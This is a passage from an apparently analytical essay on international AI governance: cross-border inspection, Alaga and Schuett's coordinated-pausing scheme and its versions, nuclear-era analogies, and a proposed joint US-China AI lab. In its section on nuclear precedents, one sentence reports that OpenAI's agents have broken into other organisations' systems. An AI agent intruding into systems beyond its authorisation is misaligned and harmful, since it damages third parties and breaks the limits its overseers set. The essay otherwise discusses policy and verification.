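Trust is harder to establish between countries. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe what an American nonprofit says about an American company. Inspections would be more credible if each country's inspectors checked the other's developers, as Argentina and Brazil do with nuclear plants, but both governments would also have to trust the instruments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what a group of AI chips has been doing that doesn't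 require both sides to trust the same processor.

### Pausing when one model fails a test

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme in which all developers stop some of their work when one of them discovers a serious danger.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
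3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they have met a safety threshold.

The scheme stops work only when there is evidence of danger, unlike a fixed waiting period after every large advance. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is responsible for checking.

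| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody formally, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

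The voluntary version depends on developers publishing test results before they release a model. If a company keeps a model for internal use, the public has nothing to react to unless an employee speaks out. A company that runs its own tests can also design them, deliberately or not, so that its models pass.

Developers can solve part of this by agreeing to have an auditor run the tests. But they would still have to police one another's pauses, and they can't tell from outside whether a rival's data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Penalties might not help much either. If a company could keep a lead worth 27 after paying a fine of 7, it would gain 20 even if it were certain to be caught.

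Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising, because it would hold every developer to the same standard and could check at least some of the pause. An auditor that tells each developer separately about a failed test may also reduce the antitrust risk. But it can test only the models it knows about, and it might test a different version from the one a company eventually uses, as happened with GPT-4. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions would reveal a substitution, but not a model the company never showed the auditor.

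The shared auditor also has to describe a failed model in enough detail for other developers to recognise similar ones. Such a warning reveals much more than a verdict on compliance, because it shows them what a rival has achieved and perhaps roughly how. It also arrives when they have most reason to want to catch up.

A legal requirement lets a regulator demand records and fine companies. It works best against a domestic company with known data centres, and worst against a foreign project outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Alaga and Schuett favour it in the long run, though they expect legislation to be slow and worry that companies would lobby for weak rules.

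False alarms would be disruptive in every version because one company's failed test pauses all of them. If each of five companies had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a test in a given quarter, the chance of at least one mistaken pause would be 23%. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold for pausing, but that makes it easier to miss a real danger. They also worry that a leading developer might report a danger dishonestly to hold back its competitors.

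A pause may not stop progress. Some safety research makes models more capable, and researchers can keep improving their methods on small models. When the pause ends, they could combine those improvements with full computing power and produce a sudden jump in capability.

### Is nuclear history the right guide?

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none matches it well. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, and governments agreed early on that they were extremely dangerous. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Private companies lead AI development, mainly for commercial uses, and people disagree about its risks.

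Strong encryption is a discouraging precedent because the American government restricted its export but couldn't stop the algorithms from spreading, partly as free software. The internet developed under open standards that its own engineers wrote when nobody saw much danger in it. Vermeer thinks methods from nuclear policy might suit AI if it poses grave risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor.

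Some parts of AI meet these conditions better than others. If large training runs are limited, inspectors can check chips and data centres. Once a developer has published a model's weights, controlling the model is much more like controlling encryption. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for deciding how to monitor large AI projects than for stopping finished models from spreading.

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew for almost two decades under a treaty without inspections, is a closer Cold War match for hidden AI progress than missiles are. If missiles are a poor comparison because they are easy to count, that treaty's failure deserves more weight.

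Direct monitoring between private companies gets harder as their number grows. Two rivals need one arrangement to inspect each other, but six rivals form 15 pairs and would need 15. With a shared evaluator, six companies need only six. American nuclear utilities have used a shared inspection body since 1979, although they seldom competed for customers. A government can also search and fine companies in its own country, whereas nobody had that power over both the United States and the Soviet Union.

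The speed of AI development is a more serious objection. American and Soviet officials could spend years arguing about how to measure an underground explosion because basic testing methods changed slowly. An AI agreement might be out of date within months. Developers could renew short agreements often, or agree on rules of conduct that don't depend on a particular technical limit. But a short agreement gives each side a chance to leave whenever it expires, and Gan's results suggest that faster growth in computing power would shorten how long any pause could hold.

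Vermeer also doubted in 2024 that there was enough agreement about the dangers, because descriptions of an AI catastrophe were less detailed than plans for nuclear war. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and the heads of several leading companies have endorsed slowing down. But governments still disagree, and in November Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

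### Building the best AI together

In April 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two countries build the most advanced AI together. They fear that a country losing the race might attack before its rival gained permanent military superiority. They don't think disarmament would work for AI, because a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose the new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth it could bring, while a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something more useful.

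Sharing would be easy, because a country can copy a model without losing its own. If the leader always shared its best model, neither country would gain a decisive advantage. But the leader could secretly keep a better model and share an inferior one. To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib propose merging two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with funding from both governments. The merged lab would build one basic model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of the computing power for running models, since a model is little use to a country that can't run enough copies.

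A joint lab would let each side see the progress made there, but either side could still run a secret project elsewhere, and that project could even use the joint lab's ideas. Each country would have to know that the joint lab was still the best in the world, which is the kind of fact that is hard to establish now.

The more computing power countries contribute to a joint lab, the less each could gain by cheating. Suppose two countries have 100 units each. If each contributes 80, the joint lab has 160 and a secret national project can have at most 20, an eighth as much. If each contributes only 40, the joint lab has 80 and a secret project could have 60. It would also be hard to keep top researchers on a secret project when everyone expected them at the joint lab.

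But a large contribution would mean redirecting chips that private companies now use to compete with one another. The United States would also give up more than China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi counted over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. These totals include much more than AI, but if AI computing power is split between the two countries in the same proportions, dividing it equally would require the United States to hand over more than a quarter of its share.

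Americans and Russians kept working together on the International Space Station because neither country could easily run it alone. The United States and China can each develop AI alone, so they would not have the same reason to stay in a joint lab at the start. They might come to depend on the lab later if both closed their own large projects, but a secret project would be most valuable then.

A joint project to design monitoring equipment would avoid most of these problems. The two countries could build and test the equipment together, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. They could do this even if each suspected the other of hiding a better AI.
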